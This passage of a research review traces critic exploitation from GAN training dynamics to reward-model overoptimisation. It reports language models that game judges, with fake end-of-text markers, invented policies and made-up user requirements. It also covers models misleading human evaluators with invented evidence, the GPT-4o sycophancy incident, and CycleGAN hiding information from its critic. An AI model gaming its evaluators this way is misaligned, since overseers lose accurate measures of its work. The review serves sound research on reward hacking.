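| Stacked GAN, cats | 5,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars | 5,000 | 50 | 2,500 |

DCGAN, a standard design of the time, produced fewer distinct faces than there were in its training set. It wasn't copying the training photographs, because the closest ones showed visibly different faces. ALI, which adds a second network that maps images back to the generator's input, did better, but its million or so distinct faces are still few compared with the variety of human faces. Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with increasingly large discriminators, keeping everything else the same. The implied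 number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theory had suggested it might, although they call this test crude.

The s² figure assumes that all images are equally likely. A generator that produced one picture 10% of the time and billions of others the rest of the time would probably show a duplicate within 20 draws. Arora and Zhang reply that this would also be a serious fault. The test also needs sharp images and a person to spot the duplicates. It gave no clear result for bedrooms, where the most similar pairs were images spoiled by the same noise pattern.

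Limited capacity and scarce data don't explain all of the shortfall. In *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets*, Tang (2020) trained GANs on unlimited artificial data. In one experiment, the "real" data came from a simple network with random parameters, so a generator with the same parameters would have been perfect, but training didn't find them. Tang then trained a new classifier, similar in complexity to the discriminator, and it could accurately tell real data from generated data. Adversarial training had therefore left a difference that a critic of that complexity could detect.

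### Why training may not settle

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to two parameters so that they could follow its training exactly. Every real data point is 0. The generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator's score is a straight line with slope ψ, D(x) = ψx. The solution is θ = ψ = 0, where the output matches the data and the discriminator's flat line gives the generator no gradient.

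With a linear loss, the discriminator maximises the real data's score minus the generated number's score, which is 0 − ψθ. The generator maximises its own score, ψθ. If both take a step of size h at the same moment, the updates are

θ_new = θ + hψ,
ψ_new = ψ − hθ.

Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with h = 0.1, training goes as follows.

| Updates | θ (generator) | ψ (discriminator) | Distance from solution |
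|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −1.41 | 0.85 | 1.64 |

After 16 updates the generator's output is almost exactly right. But by then the discriminator has learned that generated numbers lie to the right of real ones, so its line slopes steeply down to the right. This slope pushes the generator's output past 0 and takes many more updates to reverse. If training stops after 32 updates, the generator is worse than it was at the start.

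The outward drift follows from squaring and adding the two updates:

θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²).

Each update multiplies the distance by √1.01, and 100 updates multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. A smaller step slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If the two sides take turns instead, the pair keeps cycling without drifting outward, and even with infinitely small steps it stays on a circle. This happens because the discriminator's slope reflects where the generator has been. Limited capacity isn't the cause, since Mescheder and colleagues show that for this data a straight line is as powerful a discriminator as any other function.

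Their remedy, called R1, is a penalty on the discriminator for having a steep slope at the real data. In general it is (γ/2) times the average squared gradient of D over real images, which is simply (γ/2)ψ² in this example. The discriminator's update becomes

ψ_new = ψ − h(θ + γψ).

The extra term acts like friction. With γ = 1 and everything else as before, the distance after 100 updates is about 0.008 instead of 1.64.

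Mescheder and colleagues prove that full-size GANs with this penalty also converge, provided that training starts close enough to a solution, the steps are small, the generator can represent the real data and the discriminator can detect any departure from it. The proof doesn't cover how training gets close to a solution. In their experiments on images of 1,000 kinds of object, GANs soon collapsed without the penalty but trained stably with it. But Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, found that training with the R1 penalty alone diverged on a data set of stacked digits, because the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated images. Adding the same penalty on generated images made training stable.

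### Mode collapse

A mode is a cluster of similar data, such as pictures of one digit. In mode collapse, a generator produces only a few of the modes, or even a single image. This is easy to overlook because each image may be realistic. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) notes that dropping rare modes tends to make samples look better, since the generator can devote its capacity to the most typical pictures.

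They explain collapse by what the generator learns between the discriminator's updates. The generator's best strategy against a fixed discriminator is to produce only the image with the highest score, so every generator update is a small step towards producing one image. In the example of cats and dogs, the discriminator gave cats 0.36 and dogs 0.83, so the generator's best response is to produce all dogs rather than half. The best discriminator against that generator gives dogs 0.33 and cats 1, which makes all cats the best response. If the generator switches completely each time, it alternates between dogs and cats for ever, even though the discriminator is optimal at every turn. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned in 2014 against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator.

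Metz and colleagues trained a standard GAN on data in eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. Their solution, unrolling, calculates how the discriminator would change over its next few updates and trains the generator against that future version. The generator then gains little by moving all its samples to one cluster, because the future discriminator will have lowered the score there.

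They also tested unrolling on a data set with 1,000 modes, made by stacking three handwritten digits in every combination. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, a standard GAN covered about 31 modes, and unrolling ten updates ahead raised this to 327. When the discriminator was half the generator's size, the standard GAN covered 628 modes and the unrolled one 817. Doubling the discriminator's size without unrolling therefore helped more than unrolling with the smaller discriminator, which fits Arora and Zhang's measurements.

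Huang and colleagues emphasise a different cause of mode collapse. The original loss rewards the discriminator for separating real images from generated ones as two groups, and a single boundary may be enough for that. The generator can then succeed by moving all its outputs just across that boundary, wherever they land. Their system, R3GAN, uses an older alternative that scores each generated image relative to a real one, which in effect puts a boundary near every real image. In a test with 1,000 known modes, and with penalties on both real and generated images, the generator covered 693 modes when trained with the original loss and all of them with the paired loss. This shows that collapse isn't inevitable when both sides train, although the test is much easier than natural photographs, where nobody can list the modes.

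### The same failures in competitive co-evolution

In competitive co-evolution, two populations of programs evolve, and each program's fitness depends on how it does against members of the other population. *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs* (2018) points out that researchers in this field had studied most of the problems with GANs decades earlier.

One of these problems is cycling. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) compares it to an endless game of rock-paper-scissors, in which each generation improves against its current rivals but the populations make no progress in the long run. Cycling is more likely when no strategy beats all others. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) warns that cycling can look like real competition from outside. Fitness scores don't reveal it, because they only compare a program with its current rivals.

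Another problem is disengagement, where one side becomes so strong that the other can't learn from losing to it. If every program in a population loses every contest, they all have the same fitness, so there is no basis for selecting among them. A maths solver would have the same problem if its judge rejected every solution.

Early in GAN training, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The discriminator gives each image a raw score, which a sigmoid function converts to D, the estimated probability that the image is real. If the generator is trained to lower log(1 − D), the slope with respect to the raw score is −D, so an image with D = 0.001 provides almost no learning signal. Goodfellow and colleagues instead trained the generator to raise log D, which has a slope of 1 − D, or 0.999 for the same image, and leaves the solution of the game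 unchanged. This fixes one cause of the weak signal, but Metz and colleagues note that the signal can still become useless when either network far outperforms the other.

*Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists two more failures: overspecialisation, where a program learns to beat some rivals but neglects the rest, and forgetting, where it loses an ability it once had. The generator that moved from cluster to cluster was an example of forgetting.

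A common remedy is a "hall of fame", which keeps past champions as rivals so that a program can't succeed by beating only the current ones. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) similarly uses fixed "marker" individuals as reference points and reports less cycling in games like rock-paper-scissors. These references come from inside the system, so they can measure whether newer programs beat older ones, but not whether either are good by an outside standard. GANs can cycle even though their real images provide an outside standard.

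*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes attackers and defenders that keep displacing each other's strategies. When one side stopped adapting, the other soon stopped improving. The paper calls this cycling desirable for open-ended learning. This view makes sense if the aim is a wide range of strategies, but a GAN has a fixed target, so a generator that gets closer to it and then moves away has lost progress.

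### Two networks with a shared score

In the systems described so far, one network gains when the other loses. CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017, also gives two generators a shared score. One generator turns aerial photographs into maps, and the other turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators check whether the maps and photographs look real. The shared score is a reconstruction loss, which compares each original photograph with the result of translating it into a map and back. This loss is meant to make the map preserve what the photograph shows.

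Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained such a system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, and noticed that the reconstructions were too good. A pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly in the reconstruction, although the map showed that area as plain grey. When they increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern that real maps lacked. The first generator was storing the photograph's details in the map, and the second was using them to reconstruct the photograph.

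To test this, Chu and colleagues added random noise to the maps. Noise of about three of the 256 brightness levels, too little for a person to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as an ordinary JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. They could also make invisible changes to an unrelated map that caused the second generator to produce any photograph they chose. The changes needed became smaller as training went on, which suggests the second generator was becoming more sensitive to the hidden pattern. They compare this to an attack on the second generator in which training also makes that generator easier to attack.

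The reconstruction loss accurately measured how closely the result matched the original photograph, pixel by pixel. But it was a proxy for meaningful translation. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a translator that hid no extra information in the map could not have scored perfectly. The discriminator for maps was trained on real maps, but it evidently didn't penalise the pattern enough to remove it. This kind of failure is harder to correct than a generator exploiting its critic, because both generators score higher when the code works.

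### Discriminators in 2025 and 2026

Most of these results describe GANs that generate images. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the main way to generate high-quality images (Mao, Wang and colleagues, *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, 2026). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. It is trained to predict a known answer, so it doesn't have to adapt to a changing critic. GANs are still used for some specialised work. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies R3GAN to images of embryos.

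Discriminators now mostly help make diffusion models faster. The original diffusion design needed 1,000 steps per image and later methods still need tens, whereas a GAN's generator needs one. In adversarial distillation, a "student" learns to do the work of a many-step model in one or a few steps, while a discriminator compares the student's images with real ones or with those of the slower model. *NitroFusion2* (2026) and *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) both build the discriminator from a frozen diffusion model with small trainable parts on top. The second combines the discriminator's signal with another training objective, as many such systems do. Language-model researchers have also begun to train generators against discriminators.

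In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained one-step image generators with a GAN loss alone. Their discriminator, which still uses a version of the R1 penalty, passes each image through a frozen vision network and then randomly mixes that network's features. Earlier designs fixed this random mixing once at the start. With fixed mixing, the images improved quickly and then slowly got worse, while the discriminator kept confidently separating real images from generated ones.

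Li and colleagues then swapped in a new random mixing without retraining anything. The average gap between the scores of real and generated images fell from about 5.0 to about 0, so the discriminator could tell real images from generated ones only with the mixing it had trained on. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the mixed features, and these detected generated images more easily with a new mixing than with the old one. The generator had apparently corrected the faults visible through the old mixing and left others in place. Tang's new classifier had similarly found differences that training had not removed.

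Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps largely eliminated the decline and improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. FID is a standard score, itself a proxy, that compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. Two standard remedies for an overfitted discriminator did no better than 14.38. With an improved penalty as well, the one-step generator reached 11.03, compared with 19.29 for the many-step model it started from. Li and colleagues used FID to pick the best checkpoint of each run, which makes all of these runs look somewhat better than they are. Their one-step version of a newer model still scored below four-step competitors on ratings that predict human preferences.

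## What happens when a language model is trained against a fixed critic?

Measuring the harm from training against a fixed critic is expensive because researchers have to check the generator's outputs against the target repeatedly during training. When the target is human preference, each check needs many human judgements. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people.

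### Two curves that rise and then fall

Three researchers at OpenAI used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, to score pairs of answers to the same prompt, and always recorded the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the preferences. Each smaller model then served as the fixed critic for a generator. The researchers did not use the gold model in the optimisation, so they could compare its scores with the critic's to see how far the two agreed.

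The researchers plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, and set the starting generator's average score to 0. Two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the critic and the method. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak.

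The gold score peaks where its derivative with respect to the distance d is zero. For best-of-n, this gives α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and its height is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the condition is α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The gain falls to zero at about 2.72 times the distance of the peak.

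In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The following table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, the first ten answers bring most of the gain. The decline is so slow that losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each training step starts from the generator that the previous step produced.

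The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. They picked it because it fitted better than the alternatives, and it can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the critic scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Out of 100, the critic's top answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which the critic scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Scores on a single question are noisy, and the curves average over many questions, but the gold model also makes mistakes,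 as it did here by scoring the pothole above the correct answer.

Larger critics did better. With reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the critic's size, while β fell steadily as the critic grew. The position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small reduction in β can move it a long way. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and its height rises from 1.8 to 3.1.

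More data also helped once there were at least about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, critics of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the critic overrated both by almost the same amount. The larger generator gained less from optimisation, presumably because its answers were better to begin with. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

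Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly two methods optimize for the critic's score. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the critic's score.

They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart with normal errors would not have lowered the gold score.

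### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

The 2022 experiments gave no clean formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplied one. If the critic has learned from M comparisons and the generator may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The derivation starts from a simple model with a large stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of these answers is relevant.

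The KL budget K limits the gain because a generator that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving a limit of σ√(2K).

The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The critic has no information about any other answer, so the generator can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a slightly more careful argument gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

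The new limit changes the advice to designers. It holds for any critic trained on M comparisons, however well the critic is fitted, whereas the 2022 curves describe what happened with particular critics. It also implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises its square root by 41%.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and critics with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the critics on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold score each critic could reach on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest critic, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold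 model's ranking.

The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. For the smallest critic, a curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation, practically the same as the curve based on √log M, and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. √log M fitted the two larger critics better when the labels had no noise. Each fit used only ten trained critics. Because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts.

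The theory also explains why gold reward stops rising better than it explains why gold reward falls. Its proofs use an ideal critic, which scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising too hard against such a critic brings no further gain but does no harm. The declines found in 2022 must therefore come from the ways real critics fall short of this ideal. The 2026 experiments don't settle how that happens during training, because they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed generator.

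### Judges that reason before they score

Many critics are now language models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. They do better on tests where they score a fixed set of answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether they are also better to train against.

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train other judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and were trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then rewarded through reinforcement learning for matching its scores. The researchers then trained three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges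 for up to 1,200 steps, and used the gold judge to score the results on 1,000 new prompts.

Nearly all the generators eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge they trained against, but their gold scores were very different. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 means no better than chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during training |
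|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's marking criteria | 89.72 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.10 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.99 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.94 | Keeps rising |
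| 8B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.34 | Keeps rising |

How often a judge agreed with the gold judge didn't predict how well generators trained against it would do. The 14B judge with marking criteria agreed most often, yet generators trained against it lost gold score. The 4B judge that imitated the gold judge's reasoning agreed less often, but generators trained against it reached high gold scores. The agreement test used 738 answers from the same collection as the judges' training data, and none came from a generator that had been trained for a thousand steps to get high scores.

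Among the judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the fall in gold score and allowed a higher peak, much as in 2022. None of them prevented the fall, and neither did a KL penalty. Judges that imitated shorter reasoning, averaging about 43 or 200 tokens instead of 980, led to lower gold scores. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, made the decline milder but didn't prevent it.

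### How a generator fooled the gold judge

The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Liu and colleagues found this pattern odd, so they read the answers instead of concluding from the scores alone that a good reasoning judge solves the problem.

One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The generator, trained from Llama-3.1-8B against the 4B reasoning judge, refused, saying that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added a line that appeared to mark the end of its response. After that line, it wrote a note, as if from someone else, saying that the response had correctly refused the task, and invented a policy that banned 350-word essays and advice about habits. The gold judge treated the policy as real in its written reasoning, called the refusal correct and gave it 9 out of 9. The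 researchers inspected more than 100 of this generator's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

After seeing similar tricks in early trials, the researchers had already instructed the gold judge to look for answers designed to win a high score and rate them as very poor. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular trick, but the gold judge still missed it.

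The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline system. On its creative-writing prompts, the generator scored 89.6%, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, both much larger and stronger models. On harder prompts, mostly about software and mathematics, it scored only 39.1%.

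Liu and colleagues trained a second Llama generator against an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, and it did better still. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, where OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8%. Its answers contained fake end-of-text markers, praise for themselves, and made-up user requirements that the answers happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark the rival answer down for ignoring them. The generators trained from the two Qwen models didn't do as well on the benchmark, so whether a generator learns such an effective trick may depend on the starting model.

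Imitating the gold judge's reasoning probably gave the smaller judges some of its weaknesses along with its skill. The comparisons in the table fit this explanation. Language models trained against reasoning judges that had learned only from the gold judge's scores found tricks that fooled those judges but not the gold judge. Models trained against an untrained Qwen3-4B judge improved little in gold score.

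When a critic and the gold model used to check it share errors, the check can understate how much the critic overrates answers. Suppose the critic's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts, each with mean 0 and variance 1: the answer's true quality, an error the gold model shares, and an error of the critic's own. In best-of-n selection with 100 answers, the critic's top choice scores about 4.34 on average, with each part contributing about 1.45. The gold model's score includes only the true quality and the shared error, so it averages 2.90 for that answer. A researcher who treats the gold score as the truth will find that the critic overrates the answer by 1.45, when it actually overrates it by 2.90.

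A falling gold score is therefore good evidence that training has gone too far, but a rising one is weak evidence that the answers are getting better. This also applies to the 2022 and 2026 scaling laws, because the gold standard in both was another reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that its measurements leave out any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want.

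### People as the gold standard

Using people instead of a gold model helps only if people don't share the critic's errors. They may well share them, because most reward models learn from human judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their results, described below, are now disputed.

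In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks had ground truth. Several people working without a time limit had agreed on the answers to the questions, and the programming problems had about 34 tests each on average.

The generators trained only against stand-ins for the evaluators. For question answering, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the critic accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests.

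Thirty-five people then judged the question-answering outputs, spending up to three minutes on each, and ten computing and electronics students judged the programs, spending up to ten minutes on each. The outputs answered 250 questions per task and came from before and after training, but the judges didn't know which were which. They earned more for correct verdicts. The false-positive rates below cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

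| Task and critic | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct, so nearly all of the extra approval from the human critics widened the critic–truth gap. In the first row, the critics did worse than chance after training.

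The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after the model was trained (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. But the model's arguments for wrong answers had changed. Before training, they often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and the invented evidence in them was more convincing. One wrong answer about the economics of open-access journals included made-up statistics, which an evaluator gave as a reason to agree with it.

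Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program, from the trained model, passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on ground truth. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the critics' errors rather than reinforcement learning itself.

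Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the original paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, and may account for a large part of the findings. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original conclusion. They don't dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

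If they are right, the experiment still shows that outputs optimised against a bad critic can fool careful people who have a few minutes and an incentive to judge correctly, but not that ordinary training produces such outputs. The corrected run covers only one experiment, so the size of the effect under realistic conditions is unknown.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

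OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings probably made the model agree with users more. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

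Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

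The trial with users was a weak check for this fault. OpenAI's trials measure users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers, and how much they use the model. If users rate agreeable answers too highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts those ratings, just as Llama's invented policies did well with a gold judge that shared the smaller judge's weakness. The expert testers, who applied a different standard, were the ones who noticed something.

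OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own update, and it contains no measurements. The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

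## Can over-fitting to a fixed critic be foreseen and limited?

A fixed critic may have many flaws, but a generator usually exploits only a few. Designers can look for flaws before training by giving the critic wrong answers and recording which ones it accepts. For example, some language-model judges mark a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a maths problem. This test doesn't show which flaws the generator will exploit, because training can reinforce only the outputs that the generator produces.

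### Which flaw the generator exploits first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often the generator produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. They call the result exposure. With N responses per training step,

exposure = N × (share of responses with the pattern) × (judge's false-positive rate for the pattern).

This is the average number of rewards per step that the pattern earns when training starts. Suppose there are 256 responses per step. In 2% of them, the generator doesn't solve the problem but claims that its advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts this claim 61% of the time. The claim earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards per step. In another 0.5% of responses, the generator says that unnamed theorems prove the answer, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, earning 1.2 rewards per step. The generator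 should therefore exploit the claim about algorithms first, even though the claim about theorems is more likely to fool the judge. Two of the experiments had figures close to these, and the claim about algorithms came first in both.

Lyu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against seven judges, which compared its answers with an answer key. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The judge supplied the only reward, while a rule-based checker tracked which answers were actually correct. Before each run, the researchers recorded the exposure of 14 known patterns.

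The generator exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. Exposure also predicted the timing, since doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. This would be expected if exploitation begins once a pattern has been rewarded a roughly fixed number of times.

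The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the generator would exploit it. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, classified ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%) but accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

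All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the starting model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47, but if it accepts six, each gets only 0.54. On hard problems a trick is often the only accepted answer in its group, so each success changes the generator more. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted trick counted for about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The two sets also came from different sources in different proportions, which may explain part of the contrast.

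Knowing the most likely flaw is of limited use because the generator may move on to another. Exposure at the start therefore predicts the first exploit but not the last one. When the researchers blocked the winning pattern and repeated the run, a different pattern took over, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. Patterns can also replace each other without any intervention. Once most answers in a group claim to come from advanced algorithms, the group's average acceptance approaches 61%, and an answer that the judge accepts 90% of the time still scores above average. One pattern replaced another in this way in one of the two runs that resembled the worked example.

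The experiment also depended on planting the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of the 14 patterns, and three runs without planting showed no exploitation. So the researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, with about a quarter of them replaced by the patterns. In six later runs, they replaced only 3% to 3.8% and used two patterns at a time. Exposure again correctly predicted which of the two the model would exploit in every run.

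An audit of this kind needs a list of patterns, and the generator may learn one that isn't on it. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, for example, the invented policies became common only after hundreds of training steps. Auditors would have been unlikely to list them, and their exposure at the start was probably close to zero.

### How fast and how far exploitation goes

The tricks in that study are easy to recognise once someone has listed them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied judges that have no answer key and found that ordinary wrong solutions can fool them. In one example, the solver correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer.

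Wang trained two small solvers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems. Each learned from several fixed judges, giving 12 solver-judge pairs. Judge quality in the table is the judge's initial AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The false-positive rates use a cut-off at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

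| Judge for the 0.5B solver | AUC | False-positive rate, start → steps 101–150 | Solver's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% |

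Better judges tended to be exploited less, but even the best judge's false-positive rate nearly tripled. Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in the false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. Over all 12 combinations, this depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with judge quality, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Size alone predicted depth less well, since judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

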